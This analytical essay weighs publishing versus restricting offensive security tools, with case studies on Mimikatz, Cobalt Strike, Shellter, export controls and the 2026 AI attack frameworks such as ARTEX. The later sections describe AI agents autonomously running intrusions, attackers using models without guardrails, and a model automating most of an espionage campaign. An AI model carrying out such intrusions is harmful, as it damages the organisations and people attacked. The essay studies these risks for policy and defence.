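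Mudge's examples include Firesheep, a browser add-on that let its user take over other people's accounts on open Wi-Fi. Websites could already have prevented this, and he credits Firesheep with finally forcing them to do so. He also cites BloodHound, which maps an intruder's possible routes to the most powerful accounts on a Windows network. Defenders now use these maps to close the routes. A third example is his own product, Cobalt Strike, which could send its messages through the system that looks up internet addresses. Mudge says defenders knew this was possible but couldn't detect it until his tool prompted them to look.

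Mudge picked all of these successes himself. His list leaves out tools that attackers used and defenders learned nothing from, so it can't be used to estimate how often a release starts a useful conversation. Few of the evasion tools that Hilt and Zahravi counted on GitHub can have led to anything like BloodHound.

The argument that a public release may reach unknown readers who can fix a problem is strongest when nobody knows who those people are. It applies less well to Mimikatz, because only Microsoft could change how Windows stores credentials. Researchers can't predict which release will matter, and most of those harmed in the short term, such as a hospital that loses its records, have no part in the debate and never agreed to take the risk.

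### Organisations that cannot respond

Many of those people work for or depend on what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone contrast these with companies such as Google that can use a new finding to improve their defences quickly enough to be useful. Their paper is mainly about AI, but the weaknesses it describes predate AI.

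In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The first figure may understate how many small firms update promptly, since a shop with no written policy may have automatic updates switched on. Even so, it suggests that most businesses would not respond quickly to news of a new attack tool.

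Some of these organisations have decided, with some reason, that nobody will bother to attack them. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies have far outnumbered the people skilled enough to attack them, so a company with poor defences could escape attack as long as intruders' time was scarce. If they are right, tools that save intruders time are especially dangerous for such companies. Murphy and Stone infer the shortage of attackers from the number of easy targets rather than measuring it, but their reasoning supports Bejtlich's worry about the dental practice.

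Other defenders know about their problems and still can't fix them. When a serious flaw in the web software Apache Struts became public in March 2017, Equifax's staff started patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old application. The company relied on employees to know which software ran where, and nobody remembered this one. Intruders got in through it in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Other organisations have to wait for their suppliers. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, some makers of industrial equipment and network devices took weeks to release a fix, and some had gone out of business and never did.

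Extra warning time does little to help organisations that are slow to install patches. Microsoft released its patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about a month before exploit code became public and two months before the attack. WannaCry still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in damage.

Customers and the public also bear part of the cost of a breach. A company that loses its customers' personal data may pay little of what the loss costs those customers, so it can understand a risk and still decide that fixing it isn't worth the money. Publishing another tool won't change that decision unless the company expects to be attacked. Murphy and Stone think many such companies will spend more only after serious damage, and if many are attacked at once there may not be enough skilled people to hire.

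Miessler thinks a tool helps if people can make "a tangible change" after learning about a technique or suffering an attack that uses it. It may not help because the tool is so good that no realistic defence works, or because a defence exists but most organisations have nobody to put it in place. He leans heavily towards publishing more tools where people can learn from them, but is willing to discuss controls where they can't.

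Mimikatz met this condition at different times for different defenders, though intruders could use it against all of them from 2011. Microsoft could begin work on Windows as soon as the tool came out. A well-staffed company could act on the advice of December 2012, although separating administrators' accounts across a large network takes a lot of work. A small business with no security staff had to wait until it bought a computer with the protection already switched on, which for some was in 2024.

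Organisations that are slow to improve their security probably benefit from a public release mainly later, when their suppliers respond to it. If a vendor changes a default setting or an antivirus company adds a detection rule, customers who have never heard of the tool get the protection automatically. This benefit depends on what a small number of large companies do.

### Who needs the tool

Those companies don't need the tool to be public. Microsoft could have tested Windows against a private copy of Mimikatz. Its Active Protections Program already gives major security companies details of flaws before each monthly set of patches, so they can prepare detection rules. Researchers could share new attack tools with the same companies in a similar way. In-house teams and independent researchers outside the arrangement wouldn't get the tools, but a small business that relies on its antivirus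 software would get much the same protection.

However, a vendor may not act without publicity. Microsoft knew about the Group Policy passwords but only issued a warning until attacks were common. A researcher who shares a tool privately with such a vendor may get no result. Publishing a description of the weakness, or setting a deadline for doing so, would put some pressure on the vendor without giving novices a finished program. It is hard to know whether that would have been enough in the case of Mimikatz, because Microsoft had a real technical problem to solve as well as a reason to put it off.

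Owners can often check their own systems with less than an attack tool. With the Group Policy update, Microsoft provided a script that found policies containing stored passwords, so that administrators could delete them. Such a script could also help an intruder, but much less than a program that recovers the passwords. The script is close to the kind of checking tool Culp approved of in 2001. Separating checking from attacking is harder with BloodHound, because intruders can use the same map that shows defenders which routes to close.

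Professional testers could in principle use tools available only to vetted people. But according to the 2019 outline, if most testers had access, criminals would get the tools too, and the rules would end up restricting only defenders.

Full publication matters most to people whom no vetting scheme would accept. A student with no employer or references can't prove they are trustworthy, and neither can a researcher working alone in a country that vendors distrust. Small groups have also used public attack code to expose companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma Group, which supplied human rights abusers, and these groups had good reasons not to give anyone their names.

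## How releases are restricted, delayed or withdrawn

Vetting shuts out some honest people, but it is one of several ways to release a tool without giving it to everyone at once. A researcher can also wait until owners have had time to patch, publish detection rules with the tool, leave out its most harmful parts, or share it privately. The most cautious researchers keep the tool to themselves and warn only that the problem exists.

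### Delays, detection rules and missing parts

Researchers delay publishing exploit code so that most owners can patch before less skilled attackers can use the flaw. Suppose 10% of owners never install the patch, and half of the other unpatched owners install it each month. If the code comes out on the same day as the patch, every owner is exposed. A delay of one month reduces that to 55%, three months to 21%, and six months to 11%. The first month of delay therefore protects 45% of owners, the sixth protects only about 1%, and no delay protects the 10% who never patch.

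While exploit code is withheld, administrators can't use it to check that the patch worked, and detection teams have to write rules without it. Capable attackers may not need the code, because they can work out an exploit from the patch. Delay can also fail because system owners don't install the patch in time, as happened before WannaCry.

If a researcher publishes detection rules on the same day as a tool, security companies don't have to study it first. This might have helped with the Linux tool that Hilt and Zahravi followed, which security products still missed more than a year after people began sharing it. The rules put testers at some disadvantage, because their clients' security products start catching the tool. They also don't protect organisations that never install them, and attackers who can alter the tool may evade detection.

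Researchers leave parts out of an exploit to show that a flaw is real without providing a finished attack. For example, a proof of concept might open the calculator on the target machine instead of installing a backdoor. Bui, Iannone and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) point out in *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* that such demonstrations carry less risk but reveal less about how much damage a flaw could do. They suggest that developers could restrict exploit-generating programs to test environments, but admit that people with the source code might remove the restriction. SATAN's developers left out code for breaking in, and CERT expected others to add it. Once one skilled person adds the missing part and posts the result, novices can use it too.

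Academic researchers seldom discuss these choices in print. Bui and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from about two decades of research on programs that generate exploits or security tests automatically. Only five mentioned possible misuse or other ethical concerns. Some of the other researchers may have considered the risks without writing about them.

The 71 papers describe 67 separate studies, and by September 2026 anyone could download the tools from 31 of them. Three more offered their tools on request, six gave links that no longer worked, and 27 did not mention availability. Few of the papers discuss misuse, so most of the missing tools probably weren't withheld out of caution. Without the tools, other researchers can't check the results or compare a new method with an old one. Their absence probably does little to protect potential victims, because Bui and colleagues found no clear sign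 that anyone outside research was using even the available tools, many of which are hard to set up.

They also recommend telling vendors about any new flaws a generator finds before publishing the results, which only a few of the papers reported doing. This gives vendors time to fix those flaws, but someone who downloads the generator can use it to attack others.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is an example of a tool sold only to vetted buyers. Mudge developed it in 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. *Misconceptions*, written in 2019, describes a highly restricted product whose seller verified buyers and refused some overseas customers. It also says that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were using cracked copies, with the licence protection removed.

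The seller had to keep every copy away from criminals for years, because they needed to crack only one. Criminals also tried to get round the vetting. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* describes a criminal forum member who offered $25,000 to anyone in the United States who would buy a licensed copy and pass it on. That is about eight times what sellers on the Russian forum Allodi studied charged for a typical package of exploits, so vetting did make a genuine copy expensive, but criminals who couldn't pay that much could use an older cracked copy.

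Britain's National Crime Agency says pirated copies of Cobalt Strike gained a reputation from the mid-2010s as the "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. The software came with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use it. Paul Foster, a director at the agency, said it helped people carry out damaging attacks "with little or no technical expertise". He gave no figures, and police have reason to stress the danger of software they have just acted against. Still, features that help a junior tester presumably also help a novice criminal.

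Criminals used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, in which they took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Those gangs did not necessarily use Cobalt Strike in every attack, so better vetting would not necessarily have prevented them all.

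On 31 March 2023, a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security information-sharing group for health organisations, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. They could then ask internet providers to take the servers offline. Their case included copyright claims, because criminals had altered and abused both companies' code. A developer who releases a free tool could not easily make such a claim, because the developer has given everyone permission to copy it. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to recover and said the action would have to continue.

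In the last week of June 2024, police forces from seven countries and their industry partners targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week they had taken down 593. The National Crime Agency said the operation had taken more than two and a half years. The operation removed servers, but criminals still had the software and could install it on new ones.

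Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reported that, after two years, the campaign had cut the number of unauthorised copies visible to Fortra and its partners by 80%. SecurityWeek adds that the campaign had seized more than 200 domains, and that servers by then stayed up for an average of less than one week after detection in the United States and less than two worldwide. The 80% figure leaves out any copies that criminals had hidden better, and Fortra had a commercial interest in showing that it had the problem under control.

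Other companies' figures partly support Fortra's. Mandiant's investigators also found Cobalt Strike less often after the court order, but its share of their cases had already nearly halved between 2021 and 2022, so the crackdown can't explain the whole decline. Better detection and competition from other frameworks may account for much of the rest. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still called Cobalt Strike the most prominent offensive security tool. Its share of the control servers Recorded Future detected had declined, but the company had also started looking for more kinds of server, which would reduce the share even if Cobalt Strike's use had not fallen.

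Criminals had plenty of other software to use. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, found 24% more botnet control servers in the second half of 2025 than in the first. Malicious remote-access tools overtook penetration-testing frameworks as the most common type of malware on them. The crackdown probably made Cobalt Strike less useful to criminals, but there is little sign that it reduced the total number of break-ins.

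Vetting may also have made Cobalt Strike harder to get for some companies that write detection software than for criminals, who could use pirated copies. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) includes a complaint that the tool's previous owner had restricted security vendors from buying it.

### Shellter

A second restricted product leaked in 2025, apparently through a customer. Shellter Elite hides other programs from security products, so that red teams can keep using their usual software without rewriting it whenever it starts being detected. Its vendor, the Shellter Project, restricted where it sold the software and checked the organisations buying it. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER*, version 11.0 came out on 16 April 2025, and by the end of the month criminals were using what appeared to be that version to hide programs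 that steal passwords and other data. The victims included YouTube creators who received fake sponsorship offers and people looking for ways to cheat in video games.

In mid-May, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of Shellter Elite for sale on a criminal forum. Elastic Security Labs found the same licence expiry date in samples from several campaigns, which suggested that all the samples came from one copy of the tool. Several criminal groups may therefore have obtained it within weeks because vetting failed once.

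The vendor confirmed the misuse in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*, and said its vetting had prevented such incidents since Shellter Pro Plus launched in February 2023. It used samples from Elastic to confirm which customer was responsible, and said that customer would not receive the next version. The licence also had an expiry date, after which the main functions would stop working. Someone who releases a free tool normally can't trace customers or rely on a licence expiring. Despite Shellter's controls, Elastic expected the leaked copy to keep circulating among criminals and possibly reach state-backed groups.

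The leak also showed that restricting a tool can leave defenders little chance to study it before criminals get it. Shellter's free version, which has fewer features, is better understood and easier for security products to detect. When Elastic published its findings, some samples made with the paid version still had very low detection rates. Elastic released detection rules and a program for extracting the hidden malware, but only after more than two months of attacks.

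The two companies then disagreed about how Elastic should have disclosed the leak. The Shellter Project called Elastic "reckless and unprofessional" for publishing without warning it, and said Elastic had known for several months. Elastic says it identified the campaigns in mid-June, less than three weeks before 3 July, the date Tom's Hardware gives for Elastic's report. Shellter's stronger complaint was that it had nearly sent the customer a new version that was harder to detect, and that only an unrelated delay had prevented this. A short private warning would have removed that risk without keeping other defenders waiting long.

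### Outflank's case for selling instead of publishing

Outflank, a Dutch red-team company, decided that some of its tools were too dangerous to publish. Tools and research it had already shared had appeared in reports on break-ins by criminals and states. It had kept other work private because some of it had produced "mayhem-level like tools", and proposed to sell these tools only to selected red teams. It would still give talks and publish less dangerous code so that others could learn from its research.

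Outflank also argued that public tools were becoming less useful for testing strong defenders, who had learned to detect them. Building replacements took more time than a company of seven people could recoup through its own testing work, and selling the tools would pay for that time. Outflank had a commercial interest in selling them, but it accepted that it would lose customers by checking buyers and complying with export controls.

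Restricting sales keeps the tools from novices only as long as nobody leaks them. But Outflank advertised that its toolkit suited people of different skill levels, and that users of one component would no longer need much programming knowledge. If a copy leaked, those features would make it especially useful to the less capable attackers critics worry about. It would probably also be hard to detect, since customers were paying for tools that evade detection.

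The benefits and risks fall on different organisations. A bank with a good security team may need a test that public tools can't provide. A small manufacturer that has never hired a red team gets little direct benefit from Outflank's toolkit, but criminals could use a leaked copy against it.

AI companies have similarly restricted access to their models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

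### Keeping tools within a small group

Many red teams neither sell nor publish their tools. *Misconceptions* says they usually keep them private so that the tools keep working longer, and publish mainly to teach people about a technique. Its author belonged to a volunteer red team that attacks student defenders in a competition called CCDC. The team keeps most of its tools private but releases parts of them over time to help defenders. Until then, other defenders can't study those tools or test their networks with them.

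Private tools can also leak. Somebody obtained a copy of SATAN before its public release, and the Shadow Brokers published tools belonging to the NSA, which had far more money for security than any independent researcher. *Misconceptions* uses the NSA leak to argue that the industry as a whole could not keep its tools restricted. It also says that Delpy made Mimikatz open source after intelligence agents stole it from him at a conference in Russia.

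If a state agency steals a tool and keeps it secret, the agency may use it against its usual targets, but novices get it only if somebody publishes or sells it, as the Shadow Brokers did. Private sharing can therefore still protect a dental practice from novices, even after a spy agency has obtained the tool.

### GitHub's rules

A website can withdraw code that a researcher has already published. On 10 March 2021, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released patches eight days earlier, but intruders were already exploiting the flaws and tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. GitHub removed the code within hours. Critics accused Microsoft, which owns GitHub, of protecting its own product while GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' software.

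GitHub asked users for comments and published new rules that June. The rules explicitly allowed people to post exploits, malware and dual-use tools for research, but banned them from using GitHub to support attacks directly, for example by delivering malware from it. GitHub also kept the right to restrict a widely abused dual-use project during an ongoing attack. It said it would usually put the project behind a login and remove it only as a last resort, and that owners could appeal.

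GitHub's 2021 rules normally allowed a tool to stay on the site even if criminals downloaded it and ran it elsewhere. The rules therefore did little about the critics' main complaint, though they gave researchers a clearer idea of what GitHub would remove.

Removing a tool doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can post it again. Some novices may still give up if a tool is hard to find. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. The question came up again in 2026, when two AI attack frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, were withdrawn.

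### Export controls

Governments have tried to restrict some of this software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries agree which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". The definition covered software that can extract data from a device or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

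Bratus, Arce and colleagues objected in *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks* (2014) that these functions also describe a debugger, which programmers use to find faults in their own software. The text listing the functions excluded debuggers by name, but Bratus and colleagues worried about new techniques that do some of what a debugger does without being one. Their example was BlackIce Defender, which they called the first Windows firewall. It protected a computer by altering how the system normally ran, with a technique that many intruders' programs later used to hide.

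Bratus and colleagues quoted only part of the definition, however. The software also had to be designed to avoid detection or defeat protective measures, which would exclude many ordinary programming tools. Their other objection is harder to answer. A sufficiently detailed description of a flaw may be equivalent to an exploit, so it is unclear how a government could regulate one without the other. They also said that German and British laws against hacking tools had discouraged researchers, although they knew of no researcher charged under those laws.

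They feared a repeat of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. They believed the internet's main technologies developed without strong encryption at their core partly because of those restrictions, and that even government agents later struggled to communicate securely. They thought limits on exploit research could do more damage, because the theory of systems security was less mature than cryptographic theory had been.

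In 2015, the United States proposed rules to implement Wassenaar's new export controls, but withdrew the proposal after many companies and researchers objected. In 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted technical information that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to security incidents. Such exceptions mainly protect people who report a flaw to a foreign vendor or help a foreign victim, so *Misconceptions* goes too far in citing them as a sign that governments broadly accept the case for open tools. Companies that sell attack frameworks abroad may still need a licence, and both Outflank and Fortra mention export controls among the limits on their sales.

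Wassenaar's lists also generally exclude software that anyone may freely copy and pass on. A company might therefore need a licence to sell a tool to one vetted customer abroad, while a researcher could post a similar tool publicly without one. If the aim is to keep tools from less capable attackers, this is backwards, because they can get the public tool more easily.

### Warning defenders without publishing the method

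In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

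Defenders can act on this warning without knowing the method. The companies and the NSA urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers and that the companies say don't share these weaknesses. But without the method, a bank can't tell which of its systems are most at risk, so it may upgrade the wrong ones first.

The lack of detail also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting messages. On Monday, Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers said was impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin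 plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, reported that people had responded to the lack of information with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, two widely used methods, was completely broken, or that banks would be vulnerable within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement that there was no immediate threat to the public, but outside experts could not check this without the details. A clearer first announcement might have prevented some of the alarm without revealing the method.

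The companies' statement also uses a version of the "anyway" argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies accept this as a reason to look for weaknesses, but not to publish their methods. The Linux maintainers make a similar distinction for bugs found with AI.

Withholding the methods probably only delays others from discovering them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and Anthropic pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Others may also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which could help them. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations that already struggle to install ordinary patches will probably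 take much longer, and an attacker who discovers the weaknesses in the meantime could use them.

Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so cryptographers could study them without criminals being able to exploit them.

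## What happened when AI attack frameworks were published in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods secret. A few months earlier, a developer had published an AI attack framework called ARTEX on GitHub. Criminals and state-backed groups were soon using it, and other people kept distributing copies after the developer took it down in October. The case is a good test of both sides' arguments because security companies watched it closely and could count some of the copies in use. But it is very recent, and some of the figures are easy to misread.

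### What the frameworks do

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls this kind of software an agentic offensive framework (AOF). Its alert of 1 December 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, lists five examples: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

A person gives the framework a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. AI agents then make a plan, look for weaknesses and use hacking tools to test possible ways in. The agents share what they find and change tactics when something fails, so they can work day and night without constant supervision (Sabin, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, 2026). One operator can also run them against many targets at once. People still chose the targets and oversaw the work in the campaigns investigators have documented so far, according to *FBI Warns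 Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Metasploit's users had to choose an attack themselves, and a beginner who took over a machine with it might have had no idea what to do next. An AOF's agents choose both the attack and the steps that follow. If the frameworks work as described, critics would expect them to help novices more than any earlier tool did.

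ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so its user has to connect one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which was capable and fairly cheap and had no observable guardrails against this use. ARTEX organises the work, but much of the skill comes from the model. It is hard to say how much harm the release caused, because the same model might have helped the same attacker without ARTEX, only more slowly.

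Running agents also costs money, which should limit what a poor criminal can do with a free framework, but some attackers avoid this cost by stealing access to AI models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes Amazon's finding that groups linked to China used ARTEX to steal such access, then used the stolen access to run the search for more.

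### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026, according to the FBI, or in August, according to Greig, and withdrew it on 8 October. The developer said it was for authorised testing within a defined scope. The FBI says an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users marked it as a favourite within ten weeks.

The FBI has traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August, so attackers took it up within weeks of its release, much as state intruders had taken up Mimikatz. In South Korea, attackers seeking money used it against financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. Greig reports that such attacks caused national scandals in both South Korea and Japan.

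Espionage groups used the same free software. The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX in October to target more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The group planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack on customers of the IT-management company ConnectWise. In several of those intrusions, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

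Accounts of the ConnectWise attack differ on how bad it was. The FBI wrote that it "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas of a cloud service), but The Hacker News, describing Microsoft's findings, says the agents attempted to sign in to more than 2,250. A failed attempt does little harm, so estimates of the damage from ARTEX would differ greatly depending on the account used.

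Security companies had already linked ARTEX to break-ins when its developer removed it from GitHub. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes a statement in which the developer denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed-source and get no more updates.

Somebody posted an English translation on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, GitHub users had made more than 6,900 forks of it (copies they can change), according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The FBI also mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, but The Hacker News describes a program with almost the same name as a renamed fork.

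Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November and asked them about requests to take it down. The titles of his two articles are both quotations, apparently from these distributors. The first, about the code already being copied everywhere, is a new version of the "anyway" argument. The second is *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026). Removing any one copy would probably make little difference, but every distributor can say this, and ARTEX stays easy to get because they all act on it.

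GitHub's 2021 rules allowed it to put the copies behind a login. The English copy was still gaining forks in late November, so if GitHub did restrict it, the restriction didn't deter many people.

The FBI issued its alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a broader one, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. In the December alert, the FBI described ARTEX as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It named no victims and did not say how many attacks there had been. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order telling agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

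### Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and official warnings

ARTEX was the most widely deployed of these frameworks, but Cairn and PentAGI were online earlier, before June. According to Sabin, the security company Palo Alto Networks found that Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and Google found that attackers had used it to break into a target in the US aerospace sector.

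ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI towards the end of September and discontinued it about two months later because attackers were abusing it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal and that independent copies remained available. CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page had told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. Kaspersky found attackers using it against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries, where they went from exploring a network to controlling all of it.

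ThreatBook told users to question the safety of any copies that appeared elsewhere. This is good advice, and distrust of copies may be one of the few deterrents that withdrawing a tool creates. Experts can read an attack program's code to check whether a stranger has added something to it, but novices mostly can't. Thousands of people still copied the English version of ARTEX, so the risk didn't deter everyone.

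Governments in several countries have confirmed that attackers are using such frameworks, but have published few numbers. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said the number of AI agents accessible from the internet had "almost doubled" since October. That figure reflects how many people run agents, whether or not they use them for attacks. The centre had confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

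### Whether withdrawing ARTEX worked

The best data on the spread of ARTEX come from counting consoles, the web pages from which people control it. Users run the console on their own servers, and many leave it visible to anyone on the internet. Copies of ARTEX, including translations and most renamed versions, show the same icon, so researchers can find them by searching for it. Intezer, whose researchers had earlier traced public code in malware, counted consoles using internet scans from 1 June to 24 November, and The Hacker News published the results.

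| Exposed ARTEX consoles | Number |
|---|---|
| New each week in August | Fewer than 10 |
| First seen before the removal on 8 October | 831 |
| New each week after the removal | 900 to 1,300 |
| First seen after the removal | 7,596 |
| Online in the week to 24 November | About 4,200 |
| Total, 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |

Other counts are lower because they cover a shorter time. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported on 5 November that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had detected 1,465 machines running exposed copies. A week later the FBI reported more than 1,600 for early November. Greig says this figure also came from Censys, so it may be an update. Both figures count consoles online at around the same time, while Intezer's 8,427 includes every console it found over almost six months, many of which had gone offline by the end.

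Intezer counted internet addresses rather than attackers, so a user who moved to a new server appears twice in the total. Many consoles belong to researchers and red teams, and presumably more researchers set one up once ARTEX was in the news. But the scans miss any console behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the copies in the Censys count were in use alongside other malicious tools. This doesn't show whether the users were criminals, since red teams use many of the same tools.

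About 90% of the consoles appeared after the developer withdrew ARTEX, but use was already growing quickly, so the timing does not show that the withdrawal failed or made things worse. If fewer than ten consoles a week appeared in July and August, nearly all of the 831 earlier ones must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, at a rate of about 140 a week.

News coverage probably did a lot to sustain the growth. Microsoft's findings came out on 21 October, the Censys count on 5 November and the first FBI alert on 13 November. On 20 November, people were forking the English copy about once every two minutes. At that rate it would have reached its 6,900 forks in ten days, but it had been online for more than six weeks. Interest was therefore much higher in late November than its average since the removal. Something other than the removal, most likely the warnings and press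 reports, must have attracted many of those people. Price had made the same complaint about Hobbs. The FBI could hardly have warned potential victims without also telling potential attackers that the tool existed.

The effect of the withdrawal depends on how many consoles would have appeared if ARTEX had stayed on GitHub. If 2,000 a week would have appeared, the withdrawal roughly halved its spread. If only 500 would have, the withdrawal backfired, perhaps because being forbidden made ARTEX more appealing. Intezer's figures are compatible with either. They do show that the withdrawal didn't make ARTEX hard to get, which it would have had to do to keep it from novices.

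The developer's decision to stop updating ARTEX may matter more in the long run. Without updates like those Delpy made to Mimikatz, it should gradually become less useful as models and targets change. But people have already translated it and built modified versions, so development may continue without the original developer.

Withdrawing ARTEX earlier would have had a better chance of working. At the end of August, probably only a few dozen consoles were exposed, and far fewer people had heard of the tool. But a developer can't easily know at that stage that a tool will become popular with criminals, and ARTEX's developer acted only after reports of abuse.

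### Why state-backed groups used it

If the "anyway" argument is right, ARTEX made little difference to the most capable attackers. There is good evidence that some of them could build such a framework themselves. In November 2025, more than half a year before anyone could download ARTEX, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported Anthropic's finding that its model Claude had automated 80% to 90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. According to the training organisation SANS, the attackers had built their own framework for it and stepped in only four to six times to make important decisions.

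Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a similar attack on Taiwan in July 2026. AI agents working almost on their own mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The FBI traces abuse of ARTEX back only to August, so the attackers probably used a different tool. They may not have built it themselves, since Cairn and PentAGI were already public.

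Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 used ARTEX, and by late November Microsoft had evidence that other prominent Chinese state-backed groups were using it too. Like Turla with Metasploit, they presumably gained something from using a public tool. ARTEX can't have given them much deniability in the cases we know about, because CrowdStrike and Microsoft identified the groups. But if ARTEX hid another group's identity, that group wouldn't be named in their reports.

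How much each group gained depends on what it would have done without the published framework. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days and planted malware at nine. If it would have had time for only 50 targets without ARTEX, then at the same success rate it would have planted malware at about two, and the release would account for the other seven. If it already had an equally effective framework of its own, the release would account for none. Nobody outside the group knows which case is closer to the truth.

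The 2025 campaign shows that at least one group with links to China could automate its attacks without a public framework. It doesn't show that every such group could, or that each would have done so by October 2026. Even a few months' delay matters, because ARTEX attacks had been going on for only about four months by early December. If a group would have needed until the new year to build an equivalent, then without the release it could not yet have caused the harm from its ARTEX attacks in the same way.

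### "Minimal technical expertise"

The FBI says ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against many targets at once. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that AI attack frameworks like it lower the skill an attacker needs. Italy's incident-response team, CSIRT Italia, says these frameworks let attackers, "even those with little structure", work effectively on a scale that used to require skilled people and plenty of resources.

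If these warnings are right, the frameworks give novices new abilities, the kind of marginal uplift that most worries critics. But the warnings are judgements about what the software makes possible, and nobody seems to have published a case in which a known novice used ARTEX to break into a well-defended organisation. Most of the attackers that investigators have described are espionage groups or organised criminals. The FBI describes the South Korean attackers only as financially motivated, so they could have been experts or beginners.

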